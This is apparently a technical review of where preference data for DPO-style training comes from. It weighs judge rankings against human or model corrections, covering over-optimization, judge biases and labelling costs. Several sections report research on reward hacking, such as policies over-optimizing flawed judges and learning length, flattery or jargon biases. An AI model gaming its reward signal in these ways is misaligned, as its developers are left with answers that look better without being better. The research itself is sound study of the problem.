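Ranking usually means picking the best of several samples by score, which also favors samples whose scores are high by luck. Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, but the response with that score is on average only $0.5 \times 1.42 = 0.71$ standard deviations above the mean in true quality. The lowest-scoring response is likewise only 0.71 below the mean, so the true quality gap within the pair is, in standard deviations, half the gap in scores.

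Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one makes the labels more reliable. If the same judge compared two random samples, it would choose the worse one a third of the time. With the highest and lowest of eight samples, the order is wrong only about 14% of the time. The judge's mistakes mainly reduce the quality of the chosen response, which matters most if this quality limits what DPO can achieve.

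Under these assumptions, true quality keeps rising with the number of samples, but only half as fast as the judge's score. Real judges can do worse, because an unusually high score may come from a flaw in the judge that ordinary answers never expose.

### Over-optimization

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and training smaller reward models on its preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell beyond some divergence. Later researchers found the same rise and fall with DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid it.

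Aouad and colleagues worked out how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are good.

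The researchers tested how the best gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$, and the fit was only a little looser when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Growth this slow means that adding comparisons soon yields little.

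The bound assumes that whoever picked the responses for comparison knew nothing about their quality. That is true of random samples but not of corrections, which a corrector writes to improve on the model's response. The bound therefore doesn't apply to corrections, although they have other limits.

Fresh labels can reduce over-optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small policy (410 million parameters) over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest policy's answers, and the researchers retrained the reward model before training the policy again. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Repeated rounds can therefore correct a judge's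 errors, as long as each round adds new information from a better source.

A judge that does better in validation isn't necessarily a safer training target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which judges that reasoned before answering did better on validation tasks than judges that answered directly. That advantage shrank and often reversed when policies were trained against the judges.

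### Biases that do not average out

If a judge consistently favors a trait other than quality, the preference data also teaches the policy that trait. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of quality and length, both measured in standard deviations and independent of each other. The best of eight samples by this score is about one standard deviation above average in both quality and length. Training on a million such pairs teaches the policy to write longer answers as reliably as better ones.

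Repeated rounds can make this worse. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO-trained models rank their own new answers by implicit reward. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Training on such pairs produces longer answers, and the next round again selects the longest of these. The researchers subtracted a length penalty from each score, which made the chosen answers 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones on average. They also mixed in some of the original preference data. With both changes, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by more than eight points.

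Length is only one such bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The models' preferences between the two versions conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. Human raters preferred the flattering version about half the time, while prompted language models did so 75 to 85% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people on jargon in more than half of cases, even though the labellers of their training data had favoured it only slightly. Adding training pairs that rejected the exaggerated versions lowered the overall conflict to 32.5%. A judge that counts errors already favours vague answers, such as "some fruit" instead of "oranges", and a preference for vagueness adds to that advantage.

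Many judges also favour their own writing. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated themselves lower than other judges did. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines response style and the data used in later training as sources of this preference. When the policy wrote every candidate, a judge can't favour one author over another, but it can still favour samples that resemble its own style. The risk of bias is greater when a model judges its own correction against the policy's original.

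Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started. They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that the reported evidence was not enough to show that any of them had removed a bias instead of shifting it. They recommend checking several biases at once in the answers the trained policy writes, since a test on a fixed set of answers can't reveal the shift.

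### RLAIF-V's test of judge accuracy

Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested how the judge's accuracy affects training. They compared RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim scoring with two weaker versions, one with a smaller judge and one that scored whole responses, and with an existing dataset labelled by GPT-4V. They trained LLaVA 1.5 on the same amount of data from each. The last column below roughly estimates the result if every disagreement with people were a random flip. It assumes the fall from the untrained model's 54.5% is proportional to $1-2e$, and takes the first row as its starting point.

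| Source of the labels | Agreement with people (%) | Object HalBench response rate (%) | Rate expected from random flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, 34B judge | 96.7 | 20.6 | – |
| Claim by claim, 12B judge | 90.0 | 33.0 | 25 |
| Whole responses | 66.7 | 53.1 | 42 |
| Existing GPT-4V data | 92.3 | 37.9 | 24 |

More accurate judging helped a lot within RLAIF-V, and the less accurate judges did more harm than random flips would predict. Systematic errors could explain this, but so could how agreement was measured. People counted as agreeing with the judge if they thought the chosen response was at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted in the judge's favour. If a third of the pairs were ties, a judge that tossed a coin would reach 66.7% agreement. The model may have learned almost nothing from the whole-response labels because they were close to random.

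The GPT-4V data had higher agreement than the smaller judge's labels but gave a worse result. Training on it lowered the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 73.5% to 72.8%. Because the dataset was ready-made, its responses may have suited LLaVA 1.5 less well or differed more in style, and a correct label can't make up for a pair whose responses differ mainly in ways that don't matter.

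### What a corrector can get wrong

If a corrector overlooks the third cup, "three" stays in both responses, so DPO teaches the model little about the number. But some methods add a supervised term to the DPO loss, and that term directly trains the model to repeat the mistake.

If the corrector introduces a new error, for example by changing a correct "oranges" to "lemons", the pair trains the model to prefer the false word. Because the two responses are otherwise alike, training targets that word as precisely as it would with a good correction. RLHF-V's extra weight on edited words would strengthen the effect.

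When a corrector rewords a response needlessly, the policy can learn the corrector's phrasing, as supporters of ranking warn. Yu, Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the chosen responses in their ranked pairs with human-annotated answers. The labels became more accurate, but the model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They attribute the increase to shallow patterns in the text.

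A corrector can also add true details that the policy can't check. For example, a corrector with better vision might write "porcelain cups". If the policy can't distinguish porcelain from plastic, it can only learn to name a material confidently. The earlier experiment, in which GPT-4V's detailed descriptions made a model hallucinate more, suggests that this can happen.

### When corrections do more harm than good

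Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives a simple way to weigh repairs against new faults. If a share $p_0$ of answers is right at first, and a revision fixes a share $c$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $\gamma$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p_0)\,c - p_0\,\gamma.$$

When 95% of answers are already right, there are 19 right answers for each wrong one. Even a reviser that fixes every wrong answer lowers accuracy overall if it makes more than one in 19 of the right answers wrong.

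Applied to the separate claims in a description, this connects the corrector's errors to the training signal. Suppose a corrector fixes 60% of false claims and spoils 5% of true ones, and every edit has the same weight:

| Claims already true (%) | Repairs per 100 claims | New faults per 100 claims | Signal compared with perfect edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
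| 95 | 3 | 4.75 | −0.23 |

The same corrector that helps a weak policy can make a strong one worse, because needless edits can reverse the training signal. Random mistakes by a judge can only weaken that signal towards zero.

The spoiling rate can be large. In Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, a weaker model at this task. It fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 answers and spoiled only ten. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that reasoning models are especially at risk of spoiling answers when they revise their own work, because most of their answers are already right.

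### How often correctors err

People are fairly accurate at finding faults, though few researchers have measured the quality of the answers people rewrite. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) checked human annotations of 539 sentences describing images and judged 97% of the annotations correct. Accuracy can be lower on text-only tasks. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), the majority vote of five annotators matched the reference label for 90% of responses when they looked for hallucinations and 94% when they looked for omissions.

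Models are less reliable at locating and explaining errors. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) asked models to explain what was wrong with a sentence about an image and to draw a box around the relevant part of the image. GPT-5 scored 70 out of 100 for its explanations, but even by the most lenient standard, its boxes overlapped the right area enough in only 34.1% of cases. On sentences with no error, its score fell to 58. InternVL-3.5 8B, a much smaller model, scored 82 on those sentences but only 44 overall. A model that seldom objects will introduce few mistakes when used as a corrector, but it will also fix few.

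Research on text editing has measured needless changes more directly. In *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, one system based on DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in text with no errors. Passages with both language and factual errors needed only 0.72. Running the model as an agent cut the needless edits by about 64%. In *Encode Errors* (2026), the best method for Qwen2.5-14B corrected English grammar with 54.3% precision and 58.5% recall, so nearly half of its edits were not in the reference corrections, and it missed about two errors in five. Some of the extra edits may have been acceptable alternatives, but even these would add rewording to a preference pair.

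### When judging is easier than correcting

A judge only has to pick the better response, while a corrector has to find the fault and know what should replace it. In *RAGTruth* (2024), two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time about whole responses but only 78.8% about which words were unsupported. Judging has a clear advantage when the fault is obvious but hard to fix, as in a badly structured essay.

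Judging has less of an advantage over correcting when the judge has to work out the answer to check it. To decide whether "two cups" or "three cups" is right, a judge has to count the cups, and could then write the number just as easily. Judging can even be harder than correcting when two long answers have different faults, which was one argument for RLHF-V.

Telling a model that its answer is wrong is often not enough for it to repair the answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them whether their first answers were right. When told that an answer was wrong, most models then chose the right one less than 33.3% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the other three options. When told that an answer was right, they kept it 97% to 99.9% of the time. A reliable judge can therefore protect good answers from a corrector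 even if it can't help repair bad ones. More specific feedback helps with repair. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models could correct errors when given their location, and the tests of HSA-DPO also suggested that specific feedback helps.

A correction that identifies a specific error is easier to audit than a preference given without a reason. Someone reviewing the change from "three" to "two" can look at the photograph and count, but someone reviewing a ranking of two descriptions has to repeat the whole comparison. The reviewer of a correction still has to read the rest of the answer to find errors the corrector missed. Claim-by-claim ranking offers a similar benefit if the developers keep the list of rejected claims.

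Written reasons don't help if nobody checks them. In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a critic to explain which of two responses is better and then choose one. They score the choice against human labels but don't score the explanation, so a critic that chooses correctly for the wrong reason earns the same reward as one that chooses correctly for the right reason. With a correction, the edit itself goes into the training data, so a reviewer who checks the edit is checking what the policy will learn.

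### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Unreliable comparisons may be more useful for choosing training examples than for DPO. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), small language models supervised larger ones on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. The small models wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and later judged pairs of the larger models' own samples.

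Fine-tuning made the larger models better than their supervisors, but DPO on the unreliable comparisons then added little or nothing. On mathematics problems, DPO helped when a perfect judge replaced the small model. With the unreliable judge, it was hard to set $\beta$, which controls how far the policy can move. A low $\beta$ let the policy over-optimize the judge's mistakes, while a high $\beta$ kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations.

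The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, changes the demonstrations. It splits them in half and fine-tunes a model on each half. Each model answers the prompts from the other half, so it can't repeat demonstrations it has memorized. The judge compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. If the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the demonstration, up to a limit of 15% of demonstrations per round. A new model then trains from scratch on the revised data.

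This did better than DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. A wrong verdict leaves one worse demonstration in the data, but it doesn't create a direction that training can follow indefinitely. DPO did create one when a preference for three headings over two led to a response with 81 headings. The judge was still needed, because replacing demonstrations without it made the models worse.

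Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute to compare each pair of answers. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest, and another later chose the model's answer, which explained the machine learning method. Refinement again did better, but this time DPO also improved the model before levelling off, probably because people could still compare these answers fairly well in a hurry.

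The experiments tested DPO only on ranked samples, so they don't show whether it would have failed on corrected ones. They do suggest that a judge could safeguard corrections by comparing each edited answer with the original and discarding edits that aren't improvements. With the corrector in the earlier table and a policy whose claims are 95% true, a judge that was right about 80% of edits would keep 2.4 of the three repairs and just under one of the 4.75 new faults. The signal from the remaining edits would be positive again, at 0.43.

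## What each source costs

A ranking usually costs less than a correction, but the price per label leaves out sampling, judging and reading that yield no usable pair. The cost per usable pair is a fairer comparison because it includes that work.

Let $c$ be the cost of sampling and judging one response, and $C$ the average cost of sampling, reading and, where necessary, editing one. If a response is good with probability $p$ and the developers keep one pair per prompt, the chance of a usable pair from $N$ samples gives

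$$\text{ranking: } \frac{Nc}{1 - p^N - (1-p)^N}, \qquad \text{correction: } \frac{C}{1-p}.$$

With two samples, the cost of ranking simplifies to $c/(p(1-p))$, so correction is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a correction costs 100 times as much as sampling and judging a response, the correction is cheaper only on prompts that the model gets right less than 1% of the time. Larger groups of samples raise the cost per pair, since the developers pay for every sample but keep only one pair per group. With eight samples and a correction that costs ten times as much, the break-even success rate is 14% instead of 10%.

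### What people's time costs

Published prices for human rankings vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that labelled data for reward models, puts the cost at 10 to 70 cents per pair and the time at ten seconds to five minutes. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $1.30, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples.

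Prices for corrections are harder to find. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 14,461 edited responses without giving the time or pay per edit, but its procedure shows how much labour an edit can involve. Three to five people wrote feedback on each response, and a different person then edited it using the feedback from the three who agreed most. The team didn't send responses for editing if most annotators found them perfect or useless, because useless ones needed a complete rewrite. Many early editors followed their own opinions instead of the feedback, so the team had those responses edited again.

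Two smaller studies timed their annotators. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three people produce training data from 21 prompts asking for image descriptions. The annotators ranked four responses, edited one response by hand, or used the researchers' own tool, also called onPanda. With the tool, the annotator replaces the first wrong token, often by clicking on one of the model's own alternatives, and the model rewrites everything after it. If the annotator changes "three cups" to "two cups", the rest of the description usually stays consistent with the change, whereas someone editing by hand has to find every later mention of the third cup.

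In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had annotators compare two long answers and mark the passages they disliked. The model then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a preference pair. Marking the passages added only 9% to the comparison time.

The last column below is based on pay of $10 an hour, the average rate that Yu, Zhang and colleagues paid people to correct and expand image descriptions for a benchmark.

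| Task | Study | Average time per prompt (seconds) | Pairs per prompt | Labour cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank two responses | CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 | 1 | $1.16 |
| Rank two and mark faults for the model to fix | CH-Wang and colleagues | 455 | 10.4 | $0.12 |
| Rank four responses | Yang, Liu and colleagues | 684 | 6 | $0.32 |
| Edit one response by hand | Yang, Liu and colleagues | 711 | 0.95 | $2.08 |
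| Correct single tokens with onPanda | Yang, Liu and colleagues | 516 | 7.43 | $0.19 |

Prices per pair are low partly because of how pairs are counted. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, but those pairs contain only four different texts, and successive corrections of one answer share most of their words. The model CH-Wang and colleagues trained on all 1,303 of their stepwise pairs did only slightly better than one trained on 277 of them, and the difference was within the margin of error.

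Human ranking also looks less efficient if the chosen response has to be usable. In the onPanda study, the best of the four responses was usable for only 11 of the 21 prompts, so ranking took about 22 minutes per usable response, compared with 12 for editing by hand and nine with onPanda. The study was small, and some of the differences may come from the interfaces, since each method used different software.

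If people do both the ranking and the editing, the two methods take fairly similar amounts of time. Correction is faster whenever the model succeeds less than about 27% of the time, based on the study's average times for ranking four responses and editing one by hand. Yu and colleagues compared corrections with human rankings when they argued for RLHF-V in 2023. Using a model as the judge changes the comparison much more than any improvement in editing tools would.

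### A worked example

RLAIF-V's 7-billion-parameter run used eight A100 chips for 48 hours to collect feedback for 16,000 instructions, or about 86 chip-seconds per instruction. Training took another six hours, so collecting the feedback took eight times as much computation. The researchers also used about 14 chip-hours to prepare the small model that splits answers into claims, a step they would not have to repeat.

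At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the feedback cost about $770, or 4.8 cents per instruction. If we also assume that this paid for eight samples, $c$ was 0.6 cents. Banerjee and colleagues arrived at a similar figure for text. They paid 1.02 cents per pair of helpfulness responses, including 32 votes from a 32-billion-parameter judge, and 1.94 cents per pair of summaries.

Training RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight A100s, or under $16 at the same price. Most of the cost was labour, which has to be estimated because the paper doesn't report the annotators' time or pay. Hand-editing took 711 seconds per response in the onPanda study, which would cost $1.98. In *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024), annotators took about 800 seconds to turn a machine-written draft into a 170-word description. At that pace, one of RLHF-V's 64-word answers would take about 300 seconds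 and cost 84 cents. Both estimates could be too high, because the *ImageInWords* annotators were adding a lot of detail as well as fixing errors, and the onPanda descriptions may have been longer than RLHF-V's answers.

On these assumptions, RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections cost between $1,200 and $2,800. The whole RLAIF-V run, including training, cost about $860 and could use up to 32,000 pairs. The total costs are much closer than the costs per pair because RLHF-V used so few pairs.

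Muffin's error rate before RLHF-V was 74.7%, so its success rate $p$ was about 0.25. If all prompts were equally hard, eight samples would include both a clean answer and a faulty one 90% of the time. A ranked pair with a clean chosen response would then cost 5.3 cents, while a human correction would cost between $1.12 and $2.64. Human correction becomes cheaper only when $p$ falls below about 0.3% to 0.7%.

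These calculations leave out the cost of designing the instructions, hiring annotators and checking their work. They also give every prompt equal value, although developers may most want to improve the model's answers to prompts it almost never gets right.

### Three kinds of corrector

The break-even rate depends heavily on who makes the corrections. The following figures use the same $c$ of 0.6 cents and two illustrative prices for a stronger model, ten times $c$ and twice $c$.

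| Corrector | Cost per response | Break-even rate, two samples | Break-even rate, eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person, slower estimate | $1.98 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Paid person, faster estimate | $0.84 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Stronger model, higher price | $0.06 | 10% | 14% |
| Stronger model, lower price | $0.012 | 50% | 79% |

A stronger model can therefore be a cheaper source of pairs on many ordinary prompts, not just on those where the policy nearly always fails. The price depends on the length of the response and on how much the corrector reasons before editing. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for hate speech for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, while human labels cost 8.3 cents each. Rewriting an image description would take far more computation than labelling a comment, but the result shows how little short judgments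 from a capable model can cost.

Users who edit a model's output for their own purposes are the third kind of corrector. Misra and colleagues point out that developers don't pay for these edits, which keep arriving as long as people use the product. The developer has already paid to generate the original response, so the extra cost is mainly storing the edits, getting any necessary permission and filtering them. If one edit in 20 fixes an error the developer cares about, and checking each edit with a model costs half a cent, filtering costs ten cents per usable pair. The developer also can't order more edits on a particular subject, and a new product has no users to supply them.

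Ranking loses much of its price advantage when each attempt is expensive. Suppose an agent uses $1 of computation on a task, judging the result costs almost nothing, and correcting it takes $2 worth of a person's time. Then $c$ is $1 and $C$ is $3, so correction is cheaper whenever the agent succeeds less than a third of the time. With onPanda, an annotator can also correct an agent partway through a task. The annotator fixes a faulty instruction to a tool, the tool runs, and the agent continues from the result without the cost of repeating the earlier steps.

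### Access to a stronger corrector

A developer training a small model can often use a larger one as its corrector. A leading developer may have no stronger model to correct its largest system, but it can still pay experts or give a model extra information, such as test results or a reference answer. Ranking needs less outside help. In RLAIF-V, OmniLMM judged its own samples, and the process took 50 hours of data collection and eight hours of training on eight A100s.

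Licences can also rule out a model that is technically available. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues built HelpSteer3, they chose models whose licences allowed commercial use and signed a contract with Mistral for two others. They also replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations they reused, so that none of its text entered the dataset. Licences matter for a corrector too, because its words become part of the chosen responses. A judge's verdict adds no text to the training data, but the provider's terms may still restrict how the verdict is used.

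A proprietary corrector can also change during a project. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly so that an update couldn't alter their results. Developers who want to renew their corrections a year later have the same reason to prefer a corrector with downloadable weights.

### The cost of renewal

Replacing ranked samples as the policy changes mostly takes computation. Each of RLAIF-V's four rounds took about 12 hours of data collection, or $190 at the assumed chip price. Collecting another 1,400 human corrections, as many as RLHF-V used, would cost $1,200 to $2,800 each time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues cite this expense as one reason developers can't easily collect new corrections for every model.

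Human labelling can also take longer than the interval between models. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for *Skywork-Reward-V2* over about nine months. At that rate, labelling 32,000 pairs would take 11 to 16 weeks, but by the estimates above, ten people could redo RLHF-V's small set of corrections in 1.5 to 3.5 working days.

As the policy improves, the corrector also has to read more responses to find an error. A corrector reads 1.3 responses per usable pair at Muffin's error rate and 2.2 at GPT-4V's rate of 45.9%, and would read 20 if only 5% of responses contained an error. If reading a good response takes one minute, finding each faulty one at that 5% rate would take about 20 minutes, before any editing. A cheap model could screen the responses first, but it would miss some of the errors.

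Retraining a model can save time on annotation. Garg and colleagues retrained the model that wrote their first drafts after every 1,000 annotated images. With as few as 3,000 examples, its drafts grew from an average of 15 words to more than 150, which gave the annotators much more to work with. Annotators also took 30% less time and produced longer descriptions when they improved one another's work in turn than when they worked separately.

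### What happens as model prices fall

Cheaper computation favours ranking over paid human correction. If the cost of sampling and judging fell tenfold while wages stayed the same, the break-even success rate for human correction would fall from 0.3–0.7% to 0.03–0.07%. Developers could then afford thousands of samples for a prompt on which the policy rarely succeeds.

If ranking and correction by a stronger model become cheaper by the same proportion, the balance between them doesn't change, because the break-even rate depends only on the ratio of their costs. Lower model prices do make it easier to replace paid human correctors with models. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* attributes most of the gap between human and model labelling costs to models' greater speed, so the gap is unlikely to disappear if providers raise their prices somewhat.

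The savings matter only if additional pairs improve the model. Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or machine-made preference data, with the same budget for each. The machine-made pairs came from another model's samples, which a second model judged. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars' worth of these pairs, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human data never did better at the same cost. When the researchers spent $13,000 on human data, it overtook the best machine-made result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but remained behind on summarization.

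With a $13,000 budget, almost every mixture of the two kinds of data did worse on average than the better one alone. But the researchers divided the money without considering which prompts needed human help. A developer could instead rank samples wherever they differ in quality and pay people to correct responses only where every sample fails. If every sample failed on 10% of RLAIF-V's 16,000 instructions, correcting one response for each of those 1,600 would cost between $1,300 and $3,200, more than collecting all the ranked data.

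## What direct comparisons found

A fair test of which source gives better models would use the same policy, prompts and training settings for both, with the same outside model ranking the samples and writing the corrections. Few experiments come close, and many comparisons of preference data leave corrections out. *DCRM* (2025), for example, keeps DPO fixed and sorts common datasets by whether the two responses in each pair come from the same source or from different ones. None of its three categories consists of edited answers.

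### Ranking and revising the same model's answers

The closest match for text is a 2024 experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, which used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy and 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo both judged and corrected the policy's answers, with nearly the same instructions for each task. When judging, it chose the clearer, more correct and more engaging of two answers. When correcting, it improved a single answer in the same respects and was told to change as little as possible and copy the rest.

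Two more datasets served as controls. One used existing UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, and about 80% of its chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct. For the other, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer to each prompt, and this answer was always preferred to the policy's. This control matters because GPT-4 Turbo also writes part of every correction, so a gain from corrections might come simply from imitating a stronger model. The researchers dropped outputs in the wrong format and revisions that changed an answer's length too much. That left 32,000 pairs of ranked samples and about 29,000 pairs in each of the other datasets.

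The researchers trained the policy on each dataset with several losses and tested it on MixEval-Hard after each of the 18 passes. Before this training, the policy scored 41.5% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows changes from those scores in percentage points. On AlpacaEval, they tested only the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

| Training data | Loss | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
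|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 |
| Corrections | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 |
| Ranked own samples | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 |
| Ranked own samples | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 | +5.51 |
| Ranked own samples | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 | +7.63 |
| Other models' ranked samples | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 | +2.94 |
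| Other models' ranked samples | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 | +2.40 |
| Stronger model preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 |
| Stronger model preferred | Supervised fine-tuning | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 | +6.99 |

On the June questions, corrections gained up to 7.65 points with APO-zero, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, while ranked samples gained 4.65. With ordinary DPO, ranked samples gained 4.00 points and corrections 0.55. On the August questions, corrections led by only 0.6 points with APO-zero, and the two sources gave nearly the same result with DPO. On AlpacaEval, ranked samples did better with both losses.

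The choice of loss mattered much more for corrections than for ranked samples. Across the four preference losses in the study, the best August gain ranged from 4.25 to 5.35 points for ranked samples and from −1.20 to 5.95 for corrections. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A loss can lower the probability of the preferred answer. This does little harm when that answer is the better of two samples, because it is only slightly better than what the policy usually writes. But a correction by a stronger model may be far better than the policy's usual answer, and lowering its probability loses that improvement.

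### How firm the lead for corrections is

The June version of MixEval-Hard has 988 questions, so a three-point lead is about 30 questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. Each score is also the highest of 18, and the researchers used the same questions to pick the checkpoint and to report its score. The averages over all checkpoints are more reliable. With the loss that gives each dataset its best average, corrections lead ranked samples by 1.3 points on both versions.

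Most of the three-point lead also comes from trivia questions, which make up about a quarter of the June version but account for 1.8 of the points. The model trained on corrections answered 49.2% of them correctly, compared with 42.4% for the one trained on ranked samples and 34.3% before training. Revised answers to unrelated prompts are very unlikely to have taught it the missing facts, so the gain may come from how it answers, for example by being more willing to give a definite answer. The model trained on ranked samples did better on DROP, which asks questions about a passage of text (64.3% against 58.7%), and on the academic questions of MMLU (42.0% against 39.0%). Both models scored lower on MMLU than the model did before training.

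Ranking was also tested in nearly its weakest form, because the judge saw only two samples per prompt. If scores follow a normal distribution, then on average the gap between the best and worst of five samples is twice the gap between two, and the best of five is a better answer than the best of two. Drawing five samples per prompt was already common practice. Neither kind of data was renewed as the model changed, though renewal takes fewer resources for ranking.

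A further experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raises doubts about how stable the result is. APO-zero scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, so the researchers could retrain the model with each pair split into two examples that no longer had to fall into the same training batch. The best June gain from corrections dropped from 7.65 to 1.40 points, and the best August gain from 5.95 to 3.20. The gains from ranked samples hardly changed, at 4.35 and 5.60. Perhaps corrections need both responses in the same batch, so that the text they share cancels within a single training step. But each figure comes from one training run, so the drop could also be ordinary variation between runs. If so, that variation is larger than the lead corrections had over ranked samples.

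The corrections in this experiment were also substantial. An answer and its revision overlapped by 43%, measured as the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. That is only slightly more than the 39% overlap between two separate answers from the policy. In one example, the policy wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, then gave the right number, three, in the next line. GPT-4 Turbo fixed the count, but it also reworded most of the other sentences and added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The experiment therefore compares ranking with fairly free rewriting, and a corrector that changed only the number might have done better or worse.

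### Fresh answers from the stronger model

GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers gave the most lopsided results in the study. Training on them with DPO lowered the June score by at least five points at every checkpoint, and APO-zero also made the model worse. Yet supervised fine-tuning on the same answers raised the scores, and on the August questions it helped more than fine-tuning on the revisions (5.05 points against 2.70 at best). The fresh answers were evidently good text to learn from and did harm only when used as the chosen half of a pair.

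The quality of the chosen responses probably doesn't explain this result. GPT-4 Turbo wrote or rewrote the chosen responses in both datasets, and during training the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses followed similar paths. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that a model trained with a preference loss learns from any difference between the two responses, and that more of the differences in a revised pair concern quality. A fresh answer also differs from the policy's in its opening, structure and tone, so the model can reduce the loss by learning those features. Consistent with this explanation, fresh answers shared only 24% of their tokens with the policy's answers.

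Developers with access to a stronger model therefore have a reason to ask it for revisions or verdicts instead of new answers, at least if they train with DPO and use the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. The delta learning experiments got good results by pairing a larger model's answers with a smaller model's, but both were outside models, usually from the same family.

### The same comparison for descriptions of images

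He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, came closest to a matched test for vision-language models. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B with DPO on 8,000 pairs from each of several methods. LLaVA-NeXT 34B either judged the policy's samples or rewrote its answers.

| How the researchers made the pairs | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | AMBER, accuracy (%) |
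|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.6 | 25.2 | 73.5 |
| Ranking, judged claim by claim | 9.7 | 4.8 | 80.9 |
| Ranking, judged as whole responses | 25.5 | 12.0 | 73.5 |
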